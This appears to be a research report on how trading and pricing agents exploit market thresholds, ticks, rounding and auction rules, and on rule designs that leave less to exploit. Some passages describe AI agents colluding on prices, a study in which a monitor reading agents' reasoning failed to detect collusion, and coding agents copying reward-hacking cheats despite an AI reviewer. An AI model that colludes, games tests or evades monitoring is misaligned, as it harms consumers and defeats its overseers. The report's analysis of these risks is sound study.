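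However, agents could learn to exploit these thresholds too. The monitor and the researchers' score both measure concentration and specialisation, so agents that stayed just under the thresholds would appear to have reformed. Under one published threshold, a penalised firm can get relief only if the sum of the firms' squared market shares is no higher than 0.65. Two firms can meet this threshold with a 77–23 split. Lowering it to 0.60 would require a split of about 72–28, and if the agents then moved from 77–23 to that split, they would be exploiting the threshold. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test for it by moving the thresholds.

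Fines had much less effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where a language model decided how much to fine two small DeepSeek agents. The profit version of the collusion index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. Agents can predict fixed penalties more easily than a model's judgement, but the studies used different markets and models, so this result doesn't prove that fixed penalties work better.

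The same paper casts doubt on supervising agents by reading their reasoning. The researchers altered the model's internal activity in ways that moved the profit index from 0.01 to 0.78. Another model that read the written reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and a panel of seven models did no better. The researchers conclude that firms should have to obtain a certificate based on how agents behave in representative markets, with test cases that are kept off the public internet and changed often.

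One objection is that such a rule would hold software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow a rival's prices. The paper's answer is that the law tolerates this behavior because people find it hard to sustain, which may not be true of software. A more practical difficulty is deciding what to certify. An agent's prices depend on its prompt, its rival and what each agent can see, and an agent that keeps learning may soon differ from the version that passed. A certificate would have to specify those conditions and lapse when they change.

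Agents may also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer then rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Warnings from an honest agent helped more. With no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, and with two warnings only 2 did. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat.

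These were programming tasks, and a trading agent that exploits a price tick usually breaks no rule. The closest parallel in trading is a firm whose agents share a log of strategies that did well in its simulator. If one strategy profits from fills that would be impossible in a real market, marking it "rejected" may not stop other agents from copying it. Deleting it from the log, or adding a warning that explains the flaw, would probably be safer.

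### Who answers for the agent

The firm that runs an agent is legally responsible for what it does, since a court cannot fine software. Legal systems differ on whether anyone must have intended the result for the firm to be liable.

US law on market manipulation mostly requires intent. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act forbids moving a share's price to induce others to trade. The Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. In the EU, Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers trades and orders likely to mislead the market or hold a price at an artificial level, whatever the trader intended. Britain kept this rule when it left the EU. Criminal cases in Britain and under the EU's 2014 directive on market abuse do require intent.

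The agent that learned to move a financial benchmark did so because its reward included an outside contract. If nobody at the firm planned or noticed this, a US case would be difficult, while a European regulator could act on the effect. A firm that had seen the behaviour in its own tests and launched the agent anyway would find it harder to plead ignorance. Where the law depends on intent, firms therefore have a reason to avoid testing thoroughly, unless testing is compulsory.

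Article 17 of the EU's MiFID II directive requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems fully and monitor them. The detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, call for a test environment separate from live trading, a yearly self-assessment and a means of cancelling all outstanding orders at once. Britain carried these rules over into its own law. In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed credit limits. That rule controls individual orders and doesn't require brokers to examine what an agent has learned.

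Competition law usually depends on an agreement, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires one. Article 101 of the EU treaty and Britain's Competition Act 1998 also cover looser coordination, and apply to anticompetitive effects as well as aims. But firms may still observe their rivals and adapt. Oliveira Neto (2026) notes in *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* that firms whose separate algorithms arrive at similar prices break no US antitrust law unless they have an agreement. Using two agents like those Calvano and colleagues studied would therefore probably be lawful, however high their prices.

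Recent US laws target software that competitors share. Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 325 has banned using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others into adopting its recommended prices. Plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that rule out independent decisions. A 2025 New York law covers landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents through software that coordinates them. According to CCentral's *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026), a lawsuit filed in June accuses Marathon, Circle K and others of coordinating petrol prices through a program called Kalibrate. PYMNTS reports that the complaint cites the new California law. These are allegations, and the companies may have used the software independently.

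Brazil's competition authority has gone further and gained access to the software itself. It investigated Aprix, whose program recommends prices to petrol stations and whose brochure warned customers about price wars. Oliveira Neto reports that the authority's economists linked the program to petrol prices 0.5% to 0.8% higher, but cautioned that this did not prove causation. Under a settlement in April 2026, Aprix must keep its clients' data separate and tell the authority whenever a group of them reaches 20% of a local market. Aprix also handed over its source code and granted audit access, which the authority could use to simulate a rival's price cut and see what the program recommends.

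## Designing rules that leave less to exploit

Brazil's settlement with Aprix covers one company's software. An exchange, tax authority or auctioneer can instead change the rule, which affects every agent in the market, including untested ones. But a new rule usually leaves somebody worse off and often replaces one boundary with another.

### Smaller ticks

A smaller tick lets traders compete away a margin that the price grid was protecting. In the market of Cartea and colleagues, it also reduced what agents could gain by settling on a more expensive equilibrium. But a smaller tick also makes it cheaper to jump the queue. The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2024), the release that adopted the half-cent tick, describes a trader who bids $10.00 for a share and another who steps ahead with a bid of $10.000001. On an order for 1,000 shares, the second trader pays an extra tenth of a cent to be served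 first. With a one-cent tick, the same move costs $10. If anyone can take the front place for almost nothing, traders have little reason to post an order and wait, and everyone else has fewer orders to trade against.

*Tick size, market quality, and market structure* (Cespa, 2024) surveys evidence that a smaller tick can help small orders and hurt large ones. The New York Stock Exchange halved its tick from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth in 1997. Goldstein and Kavajecz found that quoted spreads then fell by 14.3% on average, but that fewer shares were on offer within half a dollar of the best quotes. According to Jones and Lipson, institutions paid less to fill orders of under 1,000 shares and about a third more to fill orders of at least 100,000. The later move from sixteenths to cents seems to have done less harm, since Eaton and colleagues found little change in what institutions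 paid.

The benefit of a finer tick seems to depend on how many ticks fit into the spread. If the spread is a single tick, nobody can undercut, and a finer tick allows competition to start. If the spread is many ticks wide, traders can already compete, and a finer tick mainly makes it cheaper to jump the queue.

Two studies of very different markets fit this explanation. Foley, Meling and Ødegaard (2022), in *Tick Size Wars*, studied European exchanges that cut their ticks to win business from each other. They gained market share at once. Trading costs fell and the number of shares on offer rose, most of all in stocks whose spread had been stuck at one tick. Dyhrberg, Foley and Svec (2022), in *When Bigger is Better*, studied a cryptocurrency market whose ticks were so small that stepping ahead of another order cost almost nothing. A larger tick reduced undercutting, increased the amount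 on offer, and lowered costs for both small and large trades.

Many traders thought that one-cent ticks had made it unprofitable to post quotes in small companies' shares, so in 2016 the SEC began a two-year pilot that raised the tick to five cents for 1,200 randomly selected stocks. Cespa reports that people largely regarded the pilot as a failure. Bartlett and McCrary found that market makers' profits in the pilot stocks faded within a microsecond of a trade, which they attribute to high-frequency traders. Lin and colleagues found that trading also shifted towards other venues, including private ones that match buyers and sellers halfway between the best quotes and so avoid the five-cent step.

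Small ticks look less favourable in a simulation with learning agents. Lussange and Gutkin (2023), in *Order book regulatory impact on stock market quality*, had 500 reinforcement-learning agents trade one stock, initially priced at £100, with ticks from a pound down to a thousandth of a penny. As the tick shrank, volatility and spreads rose and then levelled off, and the agents ended up poorer. There were about 1.9 crashes per run, whatever the tick size.

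We can learn little about boundary exploitation from this result. The simulated exchange processes orders in a random sequence, so there is no queue to jump. An agent can choose only among three levels of price aggressiveness, so it can't learn to undercut by exactly one tick. Lussange and Gutkin also cite the US pilot as support, but they mistakenly describe it as a test of smaller ticks. The pilot made ticks larger, so the rise in spreads and volatility they report would count against their result.

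### The half-cent rule

The half-cent tick has not yet taken effect. The SEC originally required compliance by November 2025 but put the change on hold in December 2024 while opponents challenged it in court. The court rejected the challenge in October 2025, and the SEC then postponed compliance twice, first to November 2026 and then to the first business day of November 2027. The SEC attributed the second delay to the number of other changes trading firms had to make in 2026.

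The rule may change again before it takes effect. In *Statement Regarding Minimum Pricing Increments And Access Fee Caps*, issued on the day of the second delay, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) directed staff to review the rule by the end of the year. An investor newsletter, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026), quotes the SEC's trading director as saying that recommendations on tick sizes will accompany a decision on another trading rule, probably in the first quarter of 2027.

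The half-cent tick is meant for stocks whose spreads would be narrower without the one-cent tick. The SEC's *Tick Sizes, Access Fees, and Transparency of Better Priced Orders* (2024) applies the 1.5-cent limit to a stock's average spread over an evaluation period, which creates a new threshold. Suppose a stock would otherwise average 1.49 cents and its market makers would earn more with a one-cent tick. If the spread were one cent wider for 2% of a three-month evaluation period, or a little over one trading day, the average would reach 1.51 cents and the stock would keep the one-cent tick.

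One market maker couldn't keep the spread wide alone, because the spread depends on the best quotes in the whole market. The others would also have to avoid quoting better prices, as the NASDAQ dealers did when they avoided odd eighths. A single trader can narrow the spread by quoting better prices, but must be willing to trade at them. The EU sets tick sizes with a table of 19 price bands and six liquidity classes, so it has many more cut-offs where the tick size changes.

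### Closing at a random moment

A soft close discourages sniping but leaves the auction without a fixed end. A random close limits how long the auction can last and makes it risky to wait until the end to bid.

Suppose one bidder would pay up to $100 for a coin. The only rival would pay up to $90 but has bid $20 so far. The rival raises its bid only when outbid, and takes a minute to do so. With a $1 increment, the first bidder can enter $100 early, win for $91 and gain $9. If the auction has a hard close, the bidder can instead enter $100 in the last few seconds, win for $21 and gain $79.

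Now suppose the auction ends at a random moment in a ten-minute window, with every moment equally likely. A bid sent t minutes into the window is too late with probability t/10. With probability 1/10, the auction ends in the minute after the bid, before the rival can respond, and the bidder gains $79. Otherwise the rival responds and the bidder gains $9. For any t up to 9, this gives

average gain = 79 × 1/10 + 9 × (9 − t)/10 = 16 − 0.9t

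| Bid sent | Chance of missing the close | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Well before the window | 0% | $9.00 |
| As the window opens | 0% | $16.00 |
| 3 minutes in | 30% | $13.30 |
| 6 minutes in | 60% | $10.60 |
| 9 minutes in | 90% | $7.90 |

Waiting until the ninth minute is now worse than bidding early. The best time to bid is when the window opens. This is a new boundary, but timing a bid to it gains only $7 more than bidding early, compared with $70 under the hard close. The extra gain is $70 divided by the length of the window in minutes, so a 70-minute window would reduce it to $1.

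A random close can also give the coin to the bidder who values it less. If the first bidder waits and misses the close, the rival wins at a much lower price, which also hurts the seller. Bidders also have to trust whoever draws the closing time, because a seller who could choose it after watching the bids would have a bigger advantage than any sniper. To prevent this, the operator can draw the time in advance, publish it in encrypted form and reveal it after the auction.

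A random closing time removes the gain from choosing when to act, but faster traders keep their advantage, as Wah and colleagues point out for batch markets.

### Replacing a jump with a slope

Rules can replace the jump at a threshold with a gradual rise. For a British business that can't raise its prices, crossing the £90,000 VAT threshold can mean a bill of up to £15,000, a sixth of its turnover. The bill could instead start at zero at the threshold and rise steadily with turnover until it reached the normal level. The table compares two such schemes with the current rule.

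| Rule | Bill just above £90,000 | Bill at £105,000 | Bill at £120,000 | Kept from each extra pound above £90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current jump | £15,000 | £17,500 | £20,000 | 83p |
| Slope ending at £120,000 | £0 | £10,000 | £20,000 | 33p |
| Slope ending at £180,000 | £0 | £5,000 | £10,000 | 67p |

With either slope, a business just below the threshold no longer loses money by making another sale. The shorter slope takes two thirds of each extra pound, which still discourages growth. The longer one takes a smaller share but costs the government more revenue.

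A slope can also be too short to help. If it covers w pounds of sales, the bill has to rise over that range by the original £15,000 plus a sixth of w. That increase is less than w only if w is more than £18,000, so on a shorter slope, extra sales would still leave the business with less money.

Each slope has a bend at both ends, so some businesses would still have a reason to stop near £90,000. The work of registering and filing returns would also still start at a single point, because it is hard to phase in gradually. Sparing small firms that work is one reason to have a threshold.

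### Averaging over periods

Taxing income averaged over several periods leaves people less to gain from shifting income between them. Under the earlier tax with a falling rate, someone who earned 200 coins in one period and none in the next paid 50, while someone who earned 100 in each paid 80. If the tax authority averages income over both periods, both people pay 80. The simulated taxpayers of Zheng and colleagues would then gain nothing by alternating between high and low income within those two periods.

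If income is averaged over fixed pairs of periods, taxpayers could still shift it from one pair to the next. A rolling window has no single boundary to exploit. Britain's VAT test uses turnover over the last 12 months, so moving a sale from December to January doesn't take it out of every 12-month total. To stay under the threshold, the business would have to reduce or spread out its sales. The drawback of averaging is that someone who has just had a bad year may owe tax because of an earlier good one.

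Averaging can also create an opportunity for exploitation, as half-hour settlement did in Australia's electricity market. The operator averaged prices over each half hour, although generators were supposed to use the price to judge when their output was most valuable. Averaging a person's income makes sense if the aim is to tax equal totals equally, but averaging does harm when a rule is meant to reward differences between periods.

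### Adding noise to a cut-off

An operator can also make the outcome near a cut-off uncertain. Suppose a marketplace gives sellers with a quality score of at least 80 a discount worth $100, and raising the score by one point costs a seller $8 without improving anything for customers. A seller who scores 70 will spend $80 to get the discount, and every seller who starts between 67.5 and 80 has a reason to pay for the points they need.

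Now suppose the chance of getting the discount rises steadily from zero at a score of 70 to 100% at 90. Each extra point raises the chance by five percentage points, which is worth $5 on average, but still costs $8, so nobody has a reason to buy points. In general, the range has to be wider than the value of the discount divided by the cost of a point, which here is $100 / $8, or 12.5 points.

Research on strategic classification examines how people change the features a classifier measures to get a better result. Braverman and Garg's 2020 paper *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* defines efficiency as the accuracy of the decisions minus what qualified people spend on changing their features. It proves that maximising efficiency requires some randomness in the decisions. In many natural cases, the best random rule gives nobody a reason to change their features.

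Braverman and Garg also find that such a rule is unstable. Once sellers stop buying points, their scores are no longer inflated, and the marketplace could make fewer mistakes by going back to a sharp cut-off at 80. Sellers who expect this will start buying points again. Braverman and Garg suggest making the measurement noisier, for example with a shorter test, because an institution can't easily undo that. They show that a noisier measurement can sometimes make decisions both more accurate and fairer when changing their features costs some groups more than others.

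Noise treats similar people differently. In the example, a seller with a score of 81 misses the discount 45% of the time, which may be hard to defend if the discount matters to its business. Noise also fails if people can easily try again. A seller with a score of 75 has a one-in-four chance on each attempt and would need four attempts on average, so the marketplace should draw the noise once per seller and keep the result for a fixed period.

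Hiding a fixed cut-off is a weaker defence. An agent that can test scores between 0 and 100 can find the cut-off in seven tries by halving the range each time.

### Safer rounding

If one party chooses the size of a transaction, rounding should go against that party. For example, a fee should round up if the trader paying it can split orders. This principle doesn't clearly apply when both parties can influence the amount. Under the US cash-rounding law, a shop can choose prices that tend to round up, and a customer can split purchases into totals that round down.

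Rounding can also go wrong inside a longer calculation, as the Balancer loss suggests. Suppose a trader owes 10/2.4 tokens, or about 4.17, and the program works in whole tokens. To be safe, it should charge 5. But a program that rounds every number up turns 2.4 into 3, gets 3.33, rounds that up to 4 and undercharges. To round a fraction up, the program has to round its denominator down. A useful test is to buy something and immediately sell it back, in many sizes and orders, and check that the trader never comes out ahead.

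A minimum trade size limits the damage even if fees are still rounded down. With a 0.3% fee and a $100 minimum, the fee on each trade is at least 30 cents and rounding down removes less than one cent, so splitting a trade can avoid at most about 3% of the fee. A $1,000 minimum cuts this to about 0.3%. But the minimum adds another boundary that agents could exploit, and it excludes people who want to trade less.

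Another solution is to round the running total. The exchange adds up a trader's exact fees, rounds the sum, and charges whatever the trader has not yet paid. Three hundred tiny trades then save less than a cent in total, as one trade would. This works only if the exchange can tell which trades belong to the same person. On a blockchain, where anyone can open new accounts, a trader could start a new total for every trade.

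### Markets without steps

Even exchanges that trade continuously restrict prices and quantities to whole steps. In *Toward a Fully Continuous Exchange* (2017), Kyle and Lee propose making price, quantity and time all continuous. A trader's order would specify a rate of trading that changes smoothly with the price.

For example, a buyer might ask for up to 1,000 shares, at 10 shares a second if the price is $10.00 or less and not at all if it is $10.10 or more. Between those prices the rate falls in a straight line:

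buying rate = 10 × (10.10 − price) / 0.10

A seller might place the reverse order, with a selling rate that rises from zero at $10.00 to 10 shares a second at $10.10. The exchange sets the price at which total buying and selling rates are equal. With only these two orders, that price is $10.05, and the buyer gets five shares a second until either order is filled or changed.

Small price improvements now bring small gains. If the buyer raises both of its price limits by a tenth of a cent, it buys 5.05 shares a second instead of 5. On an ordinary exchange with a tiny tick, the same improvement could move the whole order to the front of the queue.

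Being slightly faster also earns a trader little. In the earlier race to buy a dealer's 100 underpriced shares, the first trader to react gained 10 cents a share, or $10. If the dealer's order sells at most 10 shares a second, a trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster can buy only a thousandth of a share at the old price, and gains a hundredth of a cent. But a dealer who takes ten seconds to react still loses the full $10.

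Budish, Cramton, Kyle, Lee and Malec develop the idea in *Flow Trading*, a 2023 working paper. Their orders also specify rates, but the exchange clears them in batches, for example once a second. A trader can also order a portfolio, such as buying one share of company A for every two shares of company B sold, with limits on the combined price. The exchange calculates all the share prices together. They prove that prices exist that balance every market, and show that a computer can find them fast enough.

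Some steps remain in both designs:

- A flow-trading batch still has a cut-off, so a trader can gain by acting just before it, although each batch fills only a small part of an order.
- The trading rate bends at each order's price limits. If traders could put the two limits almost at the same price, the slope would turn back into a jump, so the exchange needs a minimum gap.
- Computers store prices and quantities to a limited number of digits, and payments end up in whole cents, so somebody still has to choose a rounding rule.

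Traders would also have to accept that orders take time to fill and that the price may move in the meantime. Removing price steps doesn't stop agents from charging high prices for other reasons, as the SAC and language-model agents did without a price grid. Both papers rely on theory and calculation and don't test their designs against learning agents.

### Searching for weaknesses before launch

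A designer can train an agent to look for weaknesses in a rule before real traders do. Thoma, Curry and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Best Response Policies in Dynamic Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for auctions with several rounds. They fixed the other bidders' strategies and used soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to find the most profitable reply. If the other bidders bid honestly, the agent's extra profit over honest bidding measures the incentive to bid dishonestly.

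In one auction, a buyer wants two units and can split the order between two suppliers, one of which is the agent. Each supplier's second unit costs four times as much to make as its first, say 1.20 instead of 0.30. An honest rival asks for 0.30 in the first round. The agent could undercut it but would earn almost nothing. If the agent deliberately loses that round, the rival has used up its cheap unit and asks for 1.20 in the second. The agent can still make its first unit for 0.30, so it can win by asking slightly less than 1.20 and earn almost 0.90.

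The trained agent found this strategy and earned 0.881 on average, compared with 0.900 for the best possible reply. It also learned to hold back in a sale of two items over two rounds, where losing the first round reveals information about the remaining rival. There it earned 0.1442 out of a possible 0.1458.

Trying every strategy separately for every possible cost would take a long time, so Thoma and colleagues reused the results of each practice auction. A bidder's cost or value affects its profit but not how the auction responds to a given bid, so the program can calculate what the same bids would have earned a bidder with a different cost or value.

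If the search finds an exploit, the rule has a weakness worth at least as much as the exploit earns, but the rule may still have a weakness even if the search finds nothing. In the two-unit auction, the agent fell about 2% short of the best reply, so an exploit worth less than that could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiments also had only two or three bidders, and the rivals never adapted.

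Some exploits are also very hard to find by chance. Suppose one works only if a trader picks one particular order size out of 1,000 three times in a row. A random attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing this, so a million attempts have about a 0.1% chance of finding the exploit. No amount of training will reveal an exploit that needs an action the agent doesn't have, such as delaying a bid in a simulator that fixes when everyone bids.

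A designer can check the search by hiding a known flaw in a copy of the rule and seeing whether the agent finds it. Thoma and colleagues similarly tested their method on auctions with known solutions. In a single second-price auction, the agent learned to bid close to its true value. A language model that reads the rule could add ideas that random trials would miss, although all the models Peng and colleagues tested missed a rounding flaw. If the market is small enough, the designer can calculate the best reply exactly, as in the tests on frozen pricing agents. This gives much stronger evidence than any search.

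### When a coarse step is safer

A price grid with small steps lets bidders put messages in their bids. In the 1990s, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold radio licences in auctions where companies bid on many regions at once and could see each other's bids. Each region had a number, and some companies put these numbers in the last digits of their bids.

In an auction that began in 1996, the telephone company US West was competing with McLeod for region 378, which covered Rochester, Minnesota. US West then outbid McLeod for two Iowa licences it had shown no earlier interest in, with bids of $313,378 and $62,378. Because both bids ended in Rochester's region number, McLeod could read them as a threat to keep raising prices in Iowa until McLeod stopped competing for Rochester. McLeod then stopped bidding for Rochester.

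Cramton and Schwartz studied this auction in their 2002 paper *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*. They found that only a small fraction of bidders regularly used coded or retaliatory bids, but that these bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it than other bidders.

Bidders can use the last three digits of a bid to send any of 1,000 different messages while adding at most $999 to the price. The FCC prevented this by making bidders choose from a short list of amounts. This made bids less precise, since a bidder may now have to offer more than it wants to or drop out, but in this auction that loss was small compared with what the seller could lose if rivals divided up the licences.

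Companies could still retaliate by outbidding a rival elsewhere, even without a code to explain why. In some later auctions, the FCC also hid who had made each bid. In a 2009 paper, *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions and concluded that the changes probably made tacit collusion harder. Their comparison can't cleanly separate the effect of the shorter list from the effect of hiding identities.

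Software agents that can name any price could also use the last digits to signal to rivals. Agrawal and colleagues suggested that language-model sellers may already signal with one-cent price cuts. A market operator who worries about such signals can hide the last digits by rounding the prices that rivals see, while trades still happen at the exact prices.
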